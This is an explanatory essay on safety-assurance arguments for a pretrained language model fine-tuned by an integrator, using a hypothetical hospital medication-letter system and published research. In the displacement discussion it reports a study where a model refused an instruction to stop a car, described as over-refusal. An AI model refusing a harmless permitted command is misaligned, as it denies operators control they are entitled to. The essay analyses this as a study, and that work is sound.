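# Fine-tuning data as the basis of an assurance argument for a pretrained model

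## Why safety engineers examine training data, and what an integrator cannot see

Most organisations that build products on large language models do not make the models. A medical software company, for instance, takes a model that a larger firm has trained on a large amount of text, trains it a little further on a few thousand examples of its own, and sells the result. This extra training is called *fine-tuning*, and the company's examples are the *fine-tuning set*. The company is an *integrator*, meaning that it adapts a supplier's *base model* and is responsible for the finished system.

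Safety engineers rely heavily on training data when they assess a machine-learning system, but an integrator that has to show its system is safe can usually inspect only the data it chose itself. Nearly all of the data comes from the supplier, and the integrator cannot see it. The integrator can instead argue from a well-chosen fine-tuning set, using it as a substitute for the data it cannot see. That argument needs five premises, all of which can be tested by experiment. It is appealing because safety engineers already argue from training data when they can see all of it.

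### How a safety argument works

An *assurance argument* is a structured set of claims, each supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers in nuclear power, rail, aerospace and defence have long written such arguments and call the complete document a safety case.

An assurance argument consists of claims, strategies and evidence. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a self-driving car that has to recognise stop signs. The top claim is that the sign detector meets its safety requirements in the environment the engineers have defined. No single test could establish that, so the engineers choose a strategy, which is a way of splitting the claim into smaller ones. Here they argue separately about how they developed the detector and how they installed it in the car. They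 keep splitting claims until each is small enough to settle with a piece of evidence, such as a test report on how often the detector finds a stop sign within 80 metres.

Every claim also comes with its context and assumptions written out, and it holds only where they apply. In the stop-sign example, the car is meant for British roads but the available photographs come from Germany, so the developers have to find and remove the signs that a British driver would never see.

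### Training data in place of a written specification

For ordinary software, engineers break requirements for the whole system down into high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, and then into low-level requirements, which state how, often in pseudo-code or formulae. A programmer can write code from the low-level requirements without guessing, and an assessor can check the code against them.

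Machine learning has no such bottom layer. In supervised learning, the kind that safety engineers know best, developers collect pairs of inputs and correct outputs, (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), .... They assume that some unknown function f produced the outputs, and a learning algorithm searches for a function h that approximates f. Nobody writes f down, so the examples are the closest thing to a specification.

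In *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning* (2019), Banks and Ashmore of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory proposed treating the training data as an abstract form of the low-level requirements. Their example is a drone that must work out whether it has landed on rough ground. The high-level requirement names four inputs (vertical acceleration, horizontal acceleration, height and airspeed) and four possible answers (in the air, on approach, landing, landed), but it doesn't specify how much vertical acceleration counts as a landing. That rule has to come from recorded landings, which can be a poor source because a very smooth touchdown in wet conditions may produce nearly the same readings as level flight but have a different label.

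Banks and Ashmore used the aviation software standard DO-178C's criteria for low-level requirements to derive nine areas in which an assessor needs confidence in the data. Among other things, the data should match the intent of the high-level requirement, be free of bias, be sufficient in number and variety, be self-consistent, and include abnormal conditions such as a failed sensor. They present the nine areas as a bare minimum and do not claim the list is complete.

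They also say that behaviour comes from the training data *combined with* the learning algorithm and the structure of the network, a qualification that matters a good deal for integrators. They do not list weights carried over from earlier training.

### The data argument in AMLAS

The University of York's method, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), turns this concern with data into a template that developers can fill in. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes the method's six stages, from scoping to deployment, the third of which concerns data.

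Its top claim is that the data behind the model are sufficient. The claim covers three separate collections:

- *development data*, on which the developers train and tune the model;
- *internal test data*, which the same developers use to check and compare candidate models;
- *verification data*, which other people gather with the aim of breaking the model, and which the developers never see.

The reason for the secrecy is that developers who know about a particular failing example can usually find a model that gets it right without fixing the wider fault that caused the failure.

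To support the top claim, developers write down *data requirements*, the properties that the data must have, and then argue for two sub-claims. The first is that the requirements are sufficient, meaning that data that met them would make it possible to build a model that satisfies the safety requirements. The evidence is a written justification, which typically draws on expert review and statistical analysis. The second is that the data meet the requirements. The evidence is a set of validation results and a log of the decisions the team made while collecting, cleaning and adding to the data. Where the data fall short of a requirement, the team has to record and justify the shortfall.

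Either sub-claim can fail while the other holds. For example, a team might satisfy every requirement on its list but have forgotten to include night driving.

Hawkins and colleagues write that data alone cannot guarantee that a model will meet its safety requirements. Sufficient data make a safe model possible, and developers have to show in the later training and verification stages that they produced one. The data argument is therefore only part of the assurance argument, even in the setting it was designed for, where every training example can be inspected.

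### Relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance

AMLAS sorts data requirements under four headings, and the safety case for SMIRK is a public example of their use. SMIRK is a system that brakes for pedestrians in an emergency, and it runs in a driving simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published its code and the whole safety case for its pedestrian detector in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. They limited the *operating domain*, the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work, to one pedestrian at a time and no other traffic, and still had twenty data requirements.

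*Relevance* is how well the data match the operating domain. SMIRK's images must show the view from a camera position representative of the one on the actual car, which excludes even good aerial photographs of roads.

*Completeness* is coverage of the variation within that domain. One SMIRK requirement is that the data include crossing pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 metres, and the team plotted the distances in its data to show that they covered this range. The number of combinations to cover grows quickly as factors are added. Hawkins and colleagues describe a classifier for 43 road signs that must cope with seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, and these factors alone give 16,856 combinations. They concede that completeness is unachievable for most practical systems, and ask developers to identify the gaps and explain why those gaps are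 tolerable.

*Accuracy* concerns whether the samples and their labels are true. In SMIRK, the label is a box around the pedestrian. The box must contain the whole person and be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that does so. This requirement was easy to meet because the simulator sets each pedestrian's position. A team that relies on human labellers has to work harder to meet it.

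*Balance* is about the proportions of different kinds of sample. SMIRK's requirements call for fair representation by gender and age. Borg and colleagues used Swedish fatal accident statistics as a guide. Adult women make up 31% of the pedestrians killed in those statistics, and the team raised the share of women in the data to 37.5% to reduce a possible gender bias. Some imbalance remained because all the children in the simulator's catalogue were boys and all the road workers were men.

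The SMIRK team trained its pedestrian detector "without any pre-trained weights", so the data requirements covered everything the detector learned from. That matters more here than any of the twenty requirements. The team generated about 185 gigabytes of simulated images and annotations with its own scripts, trained the detector on part of them, and kept the rest for testing.

Paterson and colleagues allow for inherited weights in their stop-sign example. The developers may start from a network once used in an autonomous truck, because the truck and the car see similar road scenes, so the old weights should already be close to the ones the car needs. In the example, they do not go back to the truck's training data. This looks like a reasonable shortcut for a network that did almost the same job before and can only output boxes and labels. A general-purpose language model has done no such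 single job, and it can output any text. Paterson and colleagues note that their main concern is conventional machine learning, such as image classifiers, rather than large language models.

### How a language model reaches the integrator, and what happens to it there

A language model consists of a fixed architecture and a very large set of numbers, its *weights*, which training adjusts. In the first stage, *pretraining*, the supplier feeds the model text split into tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model repeatedly predicts the next token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to reduce the model's errors. The text comes largely from the web, but also from books, code and other sources.

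A model that has only been pretrained continues text, and does not reliably answer questions or decline dangerous ones. Suppliers therefore add *post-training*, in which they train the model on example answers to sample requests, on judgements about which of several answers is best, and on tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result. An integrator may receive the model before or after this step, and "base model" here means either.

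The integrator then has several ways to adapt it. In *full fine-tuning* it trains on pairs of prompts and desired answers and lets every weight move. This takes a lot of computer memory, and many integrators prefer *low-rank adapters*, or LoRA, which leave the original weights alone and learn a small correction to them. Suppose W is one of the model's weight matrices, with d rows and k columns. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns, where r is a small number such as 8 or 16. Leaving aside a scaling constant, the adapted model runs on

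W′ = W + BA.

If d and k are both 4,096, W has about 16.8 million entries. With r = 8, A and B together have 65,536, or roughly 0.4% as many. B starts at zero, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the base model. Training then changes its behavior, but the frozen weights still contribute to every answer.

*Continued pretraining* resumes next-token prediction on text from one field, such as court judgments or clinical papers. Engineers call this *domain adaptation*, a term they also use for any other fine-tuning that fits a model to a particular field. *Preference training* uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, to make the model more likely to produce answers like the better one.

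The amounts vary widely from project to project, so the figures below are orders of magnitude.

| Training step | Who runs it | Typical amount of data | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Supplier | Trillions to tens of trillions of tokens | All, from random starting values |
| Post-training | Supplier | Tens of thousands to millions of examples | Usually all |
| Full fine-tuning | Integrator | About a thousand to hundreds of thousands of examples | All |
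| Low-rank adapters | Integrator | Much the same as full fine-tuning | Only the added matrices, often under 1% of the model's size |
| Continued pretraining | Integrator | Hundreds of millions to tens of billions of tokens | Usually all |
| Preference training | Integrator | Thousands to hundreds of thousands of answer pairs | All, or only an adapter |

A fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples at 500 tokens each contains 5 million tokens, which is one three-millionth of a 15-trillion-token pretraining run. An integrator who can review only the fine-tuning set therefore sees a tiny share of the model's training data. The ratio is a poor guide to the set's influence, though, because a little training at the end can change a model's behaviour disproportionately.

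### What suppliers disclose

Public information about the remainder is thin. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored thirteen developers on what they disclose about their flagship models, and training data properties were the most opaque subject, with an average score of 15%. Eight companies scored zero, which means they disclosed neither the size of the data nor the mix of languages or subjects, gave no outside party access, and published too little for anyone to reproduce the data. The other five disclosed the size, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta earned no other point on this subject. IBM met every data indicator, so developers that withhold this information do so by choice. Downloadable weights do not solve the problem, since none of the sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the data recipe that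 the accepted definition of open-source AI requires. Disclosure laws now apply in California and the European Union, but *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) describes the early summaries as "broad and vague". OpenAI's, for example, lists publicly available internet sources, licensed data sets, synthetic data, and human-labelled and user data. An integrator with enough bargaining power may learn more under contract. From the public record, though, it could not check a typical base model's training data for relevance, completeness, accuracy or balance, because a token count and a list of source types are not evidence of any of these.

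## The argument from fine-tuning data, premise by premise

An argument from fine-tuning data is already needed in practice. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) wrote a safety argument for steering a car by voice through a supplier's language model. The models they tested made consistent errors when turning spoken commands into driving instructions, so they concluded that an integrator would have to fine-tune a model for the setting before using it safely. They left the fine-tuning part of their argument incomplete.

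### A hospital example

A hypothetical hospital group wants help with discharge letters, which hospital doctors send to a patient's family doctor when the patient goes home. The group downloads an open-weight language model with 8 billion parameters. The supplier has published these parameters, also called weights, but not the training data. It has already trained the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

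The group fine-tunes the model on 12,000 past letters, each with a staff-checked list of the medication changes in it (drugs started, stopped or given at a new dose). The system then reads new letters and flags the changes for a pharmacist, who decides what to do about them. The obvious danger is that the system misses a change. If a doctor writes that a patient must stop taking a blood thinner and the system does not flag it, a pharmacist who has come to trust the flags may miss it too.

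Real medical developers are in much the same position. In *Evaluating Pre-trained 3rd Party AI Models in Medical Device Software Development*, St John Lynch, McHugh and colleagues describe a quiz they gave to 44 people at a medical device security conference in Boston in October 2025. Thirty per cent said they used pretrained models in developing their products, and another 9% were not sure. The researchers also ask how much extra data and training such a model needs before it is fit for healthcare, but leave the question open.

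### The argument in numbered form

The hospital group might reason that the model learned its job from letters that staff had checked, so it should do the job safely. Written out in full, that reasoning has five premises and a conclusion:

1. *Adequacy*: the fine-tuning set meets the data requirements of relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance.
2. *Determination*: the fine-tuning set fixes how the model behaves in its operating domain.
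3. *Displacement*: whatever pretraining left in the model that could cause harm has gone or cannot act.
4. *Containment*: fine-tuning changed nothing that matters beyond the intended task.
5. *Readability*: a competent review of the fine-tuning set reveals what it will teach the model.
6. Therefore, the adapted model is acceptably safe in its operating domain.

This argument is a reconstruction, not a quotation from a standard or a published safety case. Its premises are what must be true for checked fine-tuning data to support a conclusion about the whole model, whether or not the people relying on the data have them in mind.

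Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, gives "acceptably safe" a precise meaning. Ideally, for every input i,

A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i)).

Here M is the system, A(i) is the assumption that the input comes from the operating domain, and G is a guarantee about the output. For the hospital, A(i) holds when i is a discharge letter from one of its wards, and G holds when the system's list contains every medication change in that letter and nothing else. Nobody can test every possible letter, so Burton replaces the ideal with a probability:

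P(G holds, given that A holds) ≥ AC,

where AC is the lowest success rate that the organisation will accept. The five premises have to get the hospital from 12,000 checked letters to that inequality.

### What each premise rules out

Adequacy is the same claim that developers who follow AMLAS already make about their data, applied to a much smaller collection. For the hospital, it means that the 12,000 letters represent the letters the system will read, cover their important variations in sensible proportions, and come with correct lists. The claim would be false if, say, all the letters came from adult wards and the system also had to read letters from a children's ward, where doctors often set doses by body weight. A model that had learned the adult letters perfectly could still miss changes in the children's letters, so we could not conclude that it was safe across the whole operating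 domain.

Good fine-tuning data do not fully determine how a model will behave. Paterson and colleagues note that many candidate stop-sign detectors trained on the same data each come out different because training involves chance. Pretraining is a much larger influence from outside the fine-tuning set. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (Blier-Wong, 2026) describes how a model may learn the meaning of medical descriptions from general text, while the insurer's own claims data show how those descriptions relate to payments. In the hospital's case, the model learns from the letters what counts as a medication change, but it may have learned only from pretraining that Eltroxin and levothyroxine are the same drug. If it learned a wrong match between two other drug names in pretraining, it could miss a change even though every fine-tuning example was correct.

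The hospital's version of Determination is that, for any letter from its wards, the model flags what the 12,000 examples have taught it to flag. This premise is false whenever something other than the examples determines the output. The hospital would then have good evidence about one cause of the model's behaviour and none about the others.

Displacement concerns harmful leftovers. St John Lynch and colleagues warn that the text used to pretrain a model could include any amount of medical misinformation, such as the claim that an alkaline diet cures cancer. Such a leftover might do no harm in a system that only lists medication changes, so the premise allows for leftovers that remain but cannot take effect. Other leftovers can directly affect what a system does. In a test away from the road, Feakins and colleagues told one of their models to stop the car, and it refused. They connect this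 to over-refusal, a tendency to decline harmless requests. Over-refusal usually comes from the supplier's safety training rather than from pretraining, but the integrator inherits it either way.

If determination held for every letter, displacement would follow, because nothing left over from pretraining could ever change an output. But the hospital can only test a sample of letters. It might find that the model behaves as taught on thousands of ordinary letters, then find that it declines to discuss doses at all when a letter is about a patient who took an overdose. Displacement has to cover these rare cases, so here it means that nothing the model learned before it reached the hospital can make it miss or misreport a medication change.

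Fine-tuning can also cause damage of its own. The model uses the same weights for many purposes, so training it on letters could weaken the supplier's safety training or change its answers on unrelated subjects. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) documents losses of safety in publicly released models that people had fine-tuned for purposes ranging from coding to the deliberate removal of refusals. For the hospital, the containment premise is that training on the letters has not made the model behave worse at any task people will give it.

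How much this matters depends on the rest of the software. If the system accepts only letters and can output only entries from a drug dictionary, damage elsewhere in the model can affect people in few ways. If pharmacists can type follow-up questions, or a letter can contain pasted text with instructions in it, the hospital relies on behaviour that the supplier trained and that the 12,000 letters don't cover. The model could then flag medication changes correctly and still be unsafe to use.

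The readability premise is that the people who check the data can tell what the model will learn from it. For the hospital, these people are a pharmacist and a data specialist who read the letters and lists. If most of the letters come from one site, where doctors use a template with a heading for medication changes, the model may learn to copy whatever is under the heading and ignore changes that doctors mention elsewhere. This could happen even if every letter and every list is correct. Burton includes this kind of accidental pattern, called a *spurious correlation*, among the causes of error in a pedestrian detector.

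A careful reviewer might well spot the template. But if the data can teach things that no reviewer would spot, the hospital also loses much of its support for adequacy, because its evidence that the letters are suitable comes largely from people having reviewed them.

### Why a model trained from scratch needs no displacement premise

The SMIRK pedestrian detector did not need a displacement premise, because Borg and colleagues trained it from random starting weights. Training takes starting weights w₀ and a data set D, and produces a finished model:

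M = Train(w₀, D).

When w₀ is a set of random numbers, it contains no facts, biases or tendencies that anyone would need to remove. All the detector's information about pedestrians comes from D, though the architecture, the training algorithm and chance all affect what it learns from D. In the hospital's model, w₀ is the product of the supplier's entire training run and D consists only of the letters, so the hospital learns nothing about w₀ by checking D.

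The argument for a model trained from scratch doesn't need a containment premise either, since the model has no earlier behaviour to damage. It still needs the adequacy, determination and readability premises. Engineers have worried about all three for years, and the data argument in AMLAS and its later training and verification stages are largely meant to address them.

The hospital cannot realistically train a model from scratch, because 12,000 letters are far too few to teach a model to read medical English. The hospital could instead do without a general-purpose language model. St John Lynch and colleagues give the example of Ada Health, whose symptom checker relies on a specialised knowledge base and on reasoning algorithms that the company developed itself. This avoids the inherited weights, but the company had to supply the medical knowledge.

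### Replacement, difference and testing

The numbered argument supports the *replacement claim*, that assurance of the fine-tuning set can stand in for assurance of all the training data. The hospital makes this claim if its checks on the letters are its only evidence about the base model. The claim needs all five premises, because if one is false, nothing else in the argument rules out the problem that premise was meant to exclude. Paterson and colleagues come close to making the claim when they reuse the autonomous truck's weights.

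The more modest *difference claim* is that the fine-tuning set accounts for how the adapted model differs from a base model that someone has assured by other means. The hospital would get evidence about the base model from the supplier, an outside tester or its own tests, and use the letters to explain what fine-tuning changed.

This removes the need for displacement, because the separate evidence has to cover whatever the supplier's training left behind. That evidence must concern the hospital's actual use. Tests of whether a chatbot refuses to help with crimes provide little evidence about whether it confuses drug names. Determination becomes easier to satisfy, since the letters have to explain only the change in behaviour. Adequacy still matters, because a poor fine-tuning set would merely explain a change for the worse. Containment and readability matter most, because an unexpected side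 effect is a difference that the letters do not explain, which contradicts the claim.

With a low-rank adapter, the hospital can store the weight changes from fine-tuning in a separate file, but the changes in behaviour are harder to isolate.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, discuss comparative arguments like this one, which justify one system by reference to another. One of their examples is a new diagnostic tool that differs only in its interface from a tool that hospitals have used safely for two years. They caution that such analogies weaken as the two systems diverge. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, and they list it among the changes that invalidate earlier evidence, so the hospital would have to repeat the important tests on the adapted model. The supplier cannot alter the copy that the hospital has downloaded,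 which is an advantage over using a model through a supplier's online service.

The hospital could also keep the letters out of training and use them only as test data. A test measures what the model does, whatever the cause, so this use needs no premise about determination, displacement, containment or readability. The data also has to meet fewer requirements. Paterson and colleagues want verification data to be accurate and relevant, but it need not be balanced or complete, because testers should include many difficult cases.

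But test data must be independent of development, and pretraining makes this harder to establish. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that a foundation model, a general-purpose model trained on very broad data, may already have seen supposedly unfamiliar examples during training. Private hospital letters are less likely to have been in the training data than published medical exam questions.

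A test result also covers only what the testers sampled. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n randomly chosen letters is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. If the model made no errors on the 12,000 letters, the hospital could be 95% confident that the error rate was below 3/12,000, or one letter in 4,000, as long as future letters resembled the test letters. A test set of deliberately difficult letters would not support this estimate. Neither would letters already used for training, so the hospital has to decide how many of its checked letters to use for training and how many for testing.

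In Burton's framework, the integrator needs some letters to test its claims about the rest. He treats criteria for training data as one of several design measures, and expects engineers to confirm their effect by measuring failures and testing for particular weaknesses. No single category of evidence is typically enough for a convincing argument, so even an integrator that could defend all five premises would need other kinds of evidence.

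| Requirement | Replacement claim | Difference claim | Curated data used only for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Needed | Needed for the behaviour that training should change | Relevance and accuracy only |
| Determination | Needed | Needed only for the change in behaviour | Not needed |
| Displacement | Needed | Not needed; separate evidence about the base model takes its place | Not needed |
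| Containment | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Readability | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Further evidence | Testing | Assurance of the base model for the same use, and testing | Independence from all training data, and enough test cases |

### Transfer assurance

The established method closest to the difference claim comes from the York researchers behind AMLAS. *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) starts with a team that builds a machine-learning component, writes a complete safety case for it, puts it into use and later retrains it on new data. The old safety case may no longer hold because it was about a different model, and current practice would require the team to repeat the whole assessment.

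Engineers often save effort when retraining by freezing most of a network's layers and training only the rest, a technique called *transfer learning*. Picardi and colleagues propose a similar approach to the safety case, called *transfer assurance*, in which the team keeps parts of the case fixed and reassesses the others. The process has three stages.

1. *Initial development.* The team builds the component and writes a full safety case using AMLAS. It then looks through the case for assumptions that could stop being true, and builds monitors to watch for this. If the team trained a speech recogniser on adult voices, for instance, it needs a monitor that detects when a speaker is not an adult.
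2. *Change analysis.* A monitor raises an alert, or a developer wants to improve the model. People then judge how the change affects the safety case and record their reasoning in a change impact report. They may be able to avoid retraining by restricting how the system operates. If they do need to retrain, they plan the retraining and the new assurance work together, so that as much of the old case as possible survives.
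3. *Redevelopment.* The team retrains the model and repeats only the affected parts of AMLAS. If it has added a new subclass of object, it must justify how it collected and labelled the new examples, but it may not need to re-examine the historic data or the frozen parts of the model. It then updates the safety case and the monitors, and puts the new model into use.

Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022), in *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, take a more automated approach to the same problem. They tag the parts of a safety argument and turn each piece of evidence into a numerical measure or a logical formula, which should make it easier to find and recheck whatever a change has affected.

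The hospital cannot treat its fine-tuning as a change of this kind and reassess only the parts of the base model's safety case that the letters affect, because the method starts from a complete AMLAS case for the original model, including an argument about its training data. The hospital has no such case and cannot write one without seeing the supplier's data.

Teams that do have the original case may still be unable to predict "how even small changes in the development data may affect the model", as Picardi and colleagues warn. They say they do not yet have a strategy for partial assurance of models that learn incrementally, and in 2025 Paterson and colleagues still described the wider work on assurance throughout a system's life as ongoing. If the hospital later added 300 letters from a new ward, it could not assume the model would read all its other letters as before.

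## Whether a fine-tuning set can meet the usual data requirements

Engineers drew up the usual data requirements for models trained from scratch. The hospital group's model already contains a good deal of medical knowledge, so meeting each requirement doesn't support the same conclusions about it. This complicates the adequacy premise, which looks like the safest of the five because the group can check all 12,000 of its letters against the requirements.

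### Relevance

The hospital should have little trouble showing that its data are relevant. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) points out that data collected while the planned system is in use are relevant by definition, although developers can rarely get everything they need that way. The hospital's archive of discharge letters comes close to such data, because its own doctors wrote the letters for the same family doctors and about the same kinds of patient.

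The hospital would still have to check for *data leakage*, which occurs when training data contain information that the running system won't have. Suppose pharmacists used to type corrections into letters after checking them. A model trained on the archive could learn to rely on those corrections and then fail on new letters that no pharmacist has checked. Ashmore and colleagues list detecting leakage as an open problem, but somebody who knows how letters move through the hospital could probably spot this case.

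The hospital cannot apply the requirement to the model's pretraining text. The stop-sign developers could remove unsuitable German signs from their data, but the hospital cannot remove American brand names or withdrawn dosing advice from that text. It can therefore show that its letters suit the job, but not that the model's existing knowledge does.

### Completeness

Suppose the hospital decides that its letters should cover five age bands, four sites, three kinds of medication change, six specialties, two layouts (template or free text) and four bands for the number of drugs a patient takes. That gives

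5 × 4 × 3 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 2,880

combinations, or about four letters for each, if we count one change per letter. Even if every combination were equally likely, chance alone would leave about 45 of them with no letters at all. Real letters bunch together much more than that. A seventh factor with five levels would raise the count to 14,400, which is more than the number of letters.

Rare features cause trouble sooner. Say that 1% of letters mention methotrexate, an arthritis drug that patients take once a week, and that 2% are corrected versions of an earlier letter. If the two features are independent, the expected number of letters with both is

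12,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2.4,

and the chance that the set contains none is (1 − 0.0002)¹²'⁰⁰⁰, or about 9%. With a third independent feature, found in 5% of letters, the expected number falls to 0.12 and the chance of having none rises to 89%. To expect even ten corrected letters about methotrexate, the hospital would need 50,000 letters. It could search the archive for the cases it lacks or write artificial ones, but then it would have to show that the artificial letters resemble real ones, which Ashmore and colleagues also count as an unsolved problem.

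All this assumes the hospital has thought of the right factors. Ashmore and colleagues distinguish the *input domain*, everything the software can accept, from the narrower operating domain. They add a *failure domain* (inputs that arrive because something else has broken) and an *adversarial domain* (inputs from an attacker). For the hospital, a badly worded letter belongs to the operating domain, while a letter that a software fault has cut off halfway belongs to the failure domain.

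It helped the SMIRK team that it could describe its operating domain with a few physical quantities, such as the pedestrian's distance from the car. No short list of measurements describes the letters a doctor might write, because a doctor can type anything and one added "not" can reverse an instruction. This difference does not come from the number of possible inputs, since there are about 10¹⁵⁷⁰⁰⁰ possible grey-scale images of just 256 by 256 pixels, far more than there are possible thousand-word letters. Ashmore and colleagues say that even for ordinary machine learning, nobody has a settled way to measure completeness across the operating domain.

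Pretraining makes the count harder to interpret. A model trained from scratch learns nothing about a drug that is missing from its training data. The hospital's model may handle a drug well even if none of the 12,000 letters mention it, because it learned about the drug in pretraining. It may also have learned something false. An empty cell therefore marks a gap in the fine-tuning data, and the hospital has to test the model to find out how it handles those cases.

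### Accuracy, and correct labels that do harm

Accuracy starts with correct lists of medication changes, and careful labelling is worth the effort. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal scans in which the same model made 30% fewer errors after three specialists settled the labels by adjudication instead of majority vote.

With a pretrained model, though, a correct label can still do harm. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) was an influential early test of this, using PaLM 2-S, a Google model that is now several generations old. The researchers asked the base model short factual questions, such as where a place is, using ten different prompts for each question and repeated random sampling. If the model never gave the right answer, they classed the fact as unknown. They then built fine-tuning sets of equal size, all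 with correct answers, that differed only in their share of unknown facts.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. When the researchers stopped training at the point where accuracy on separate questions peaked, the model had learned few of these facts, and they did almost no harm. Longer training did more harm. A model trained only on unknown facts scored 37.5% on the test questions at the early stopping point and 25.8% once it had learned the whole set. Over the same interval, its score on questions that the base model had reliably answered fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

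Gekhman and colleagues fitted a simple formula to all their runs:

accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U.

K is the fraction of the fine-tuning set made up of known facts that the model has learned, and U is the corresponding fraction for unknown facts. If half the set is unknown and the model learns all of that half, the formula predicts that accuracy will fall by about four points. In the actual runs with such a set, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. Accuracy also fell, but by less, on kinds of question that were not in the fine-tuning set.

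That experiment used one model and one style of question. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated it on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They trained on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and tracked accuracy on a separate group of facts that the model already knew. In their main example, this accuracy reached 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. When they left the unknown facts out, it stayed at about 96%. Low-rank adapters did little to prevent the loss.

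The overall share of unfamiliar facts in a fine-tuning set is a poor guide to how much harm they do. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented people with four attributes each, such as a university and a birth year, and controlled which of these facts the model had seen before fine-tuning. When every training example about one attribute was new, accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half, and scores on unrelated real-world questions fell too. Even a small number of examples did marked harm if all of them were new. Mixing in familiar examples of the same attribute reduced the harm considerably.

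Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that the model learns to guess, because training rewards it for answers it had no basis for. Kaplan and colleagues argue instead that new facts overwrite similar old ones. They taught a model the countries of up to a million invented places. When the places had names like "Bergadena", assembled from pieces of real names, accuracy on real places fell by as much as 39 points. When they had random codes instead, it fell by at most 4, although the model had learned just as many new facts. A pure guessing habit should have done similar damage in both cases. This is good evidence for interference between similar names, but it only concerns facts the model once had right, and a model could still learn to guess about things it never knew.

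Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to that in *Stick to What You Know*, using long answers to open questions. They broke each training answer into separate claims and quizzed the base model, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3, on every claim that needed outside knowledge. For each claim, they asked five differently worded questions and sampled two answers to each. They counted a claim as known if at least two questions drew a correct answer and no more than two drew a contradictory one. In an ordinary public fine-tuning set, about 79% of the claims needing outside knowledge met this test.

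Becker and colleagues then varied the proportion of known claims in the training data. When the model trained only on known claims, evidence supported 84.7% of what it later wrote about 500 test subjects. The figure was 78.7% when half the claims were known and 79.0% when none were. So the benefit appeared only when they removed all the unfamiliar claims, which doesn't fit the linear relationship that Gekhman and colleagues found. However, Becker and colleagues ran this comparison on a single model and data set, and the training answers also differed in how many claims they contained. Training only on known claims also had a drawback, since the model declined to answer on 97 subjects, compared with 45 when half the claims were known.

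These results are less alarming for the hospital because its model is given the letter in its prompt, while the models in the experiments had to answer from memory. Becker and colleagues exclude any claim that the prompt already contains, and by that standard most entries in the medication lists are harmless. The exceptions are entries that need a fact from outside the letter. A list might say "levothyroxine" where the doctor wrote "Eltroxin", or spell out an abbreviation that only one ward uses. The experiment by Dang and colleagues suggests that the abbreviations are more worrying, because the base model has probably not learned any of them.

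The hospital could keep the lists in the doctors' own words and translate them with an ordinary lookup table. It could also stop training early, though Gekhman and colleagues warn that this may work less well when a model is learning several tasks with different stopping points. A third option is to train only the attention layers, the parts of the network that carry information between words. When Kaplan and colleagues did this, their model learned the task but almost none of the new facts, and its accuracy on old facts stayed at 93%. If the hospital wants the model to learn new facts, it can use *self-distillation*, which penalises the model for drifting from the answers of an earlier copy of itself. Kaplan and colleagues found that this cut the drop in accuracy on old facts from about 15 points to about 2.

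So the hospital can't tell from the letters alone whether its labels are good enough. A set that suits one base model may contain many facts that another didn't learn in pretraining, so the hospital would have to screen the set again if it changed supplier.

### Balance

Imbalance is easy to measure and can be severe. Hawkins and colleagues mention a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure whose training data came mostly (93.6%) from male patients. The hospital could avoid this by choosing letters so that half are about women.

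A balanced fine-tuning set does not show that the model is balanced, because the model also learned from pretraining text whose proportions only the supplier knows. If the base model performs well on letters about adults and badly on letters about children, fine-tuning on equal numbers of each could leave much of that gap. Including more letters about children might work better, but the hospital could not tell from the letters how many more it would need.

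Gekhman and colleagues saw the same dependence on the base model when they compared sets of facts for fine-tuning. Training on facts that the base model got right under some prompts but not others gave 43.6% accuracy, against 40.5% for the facts it got right most reliably. They could discover this only by testing the base model first.

Ashmore and colleagues list as an open problem, even without pretraining, how an unevenly distributed feature such as age affects a model's behaviour and how to correct for it. Giving rare cases more weight is the usual remedy, but it can fail in deep networks that train for many passes over the data. It is more practical for the hospital to measure errors separately for each group of patients, before and after fine-tuning.

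### Test data the model may already have seen

Because of the gaps in completeness and balance, the hospital has to fall back on testing, which requires data the model hasn't learned from. Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to log how they kept verification data away from the development team. The more critical the system, the more separation they ask for, such as data from different hospitals or testers from a different organisation. With a pretrained model, the supplier is effectively part of the development team, and the hospital cannot log what the supplier did.

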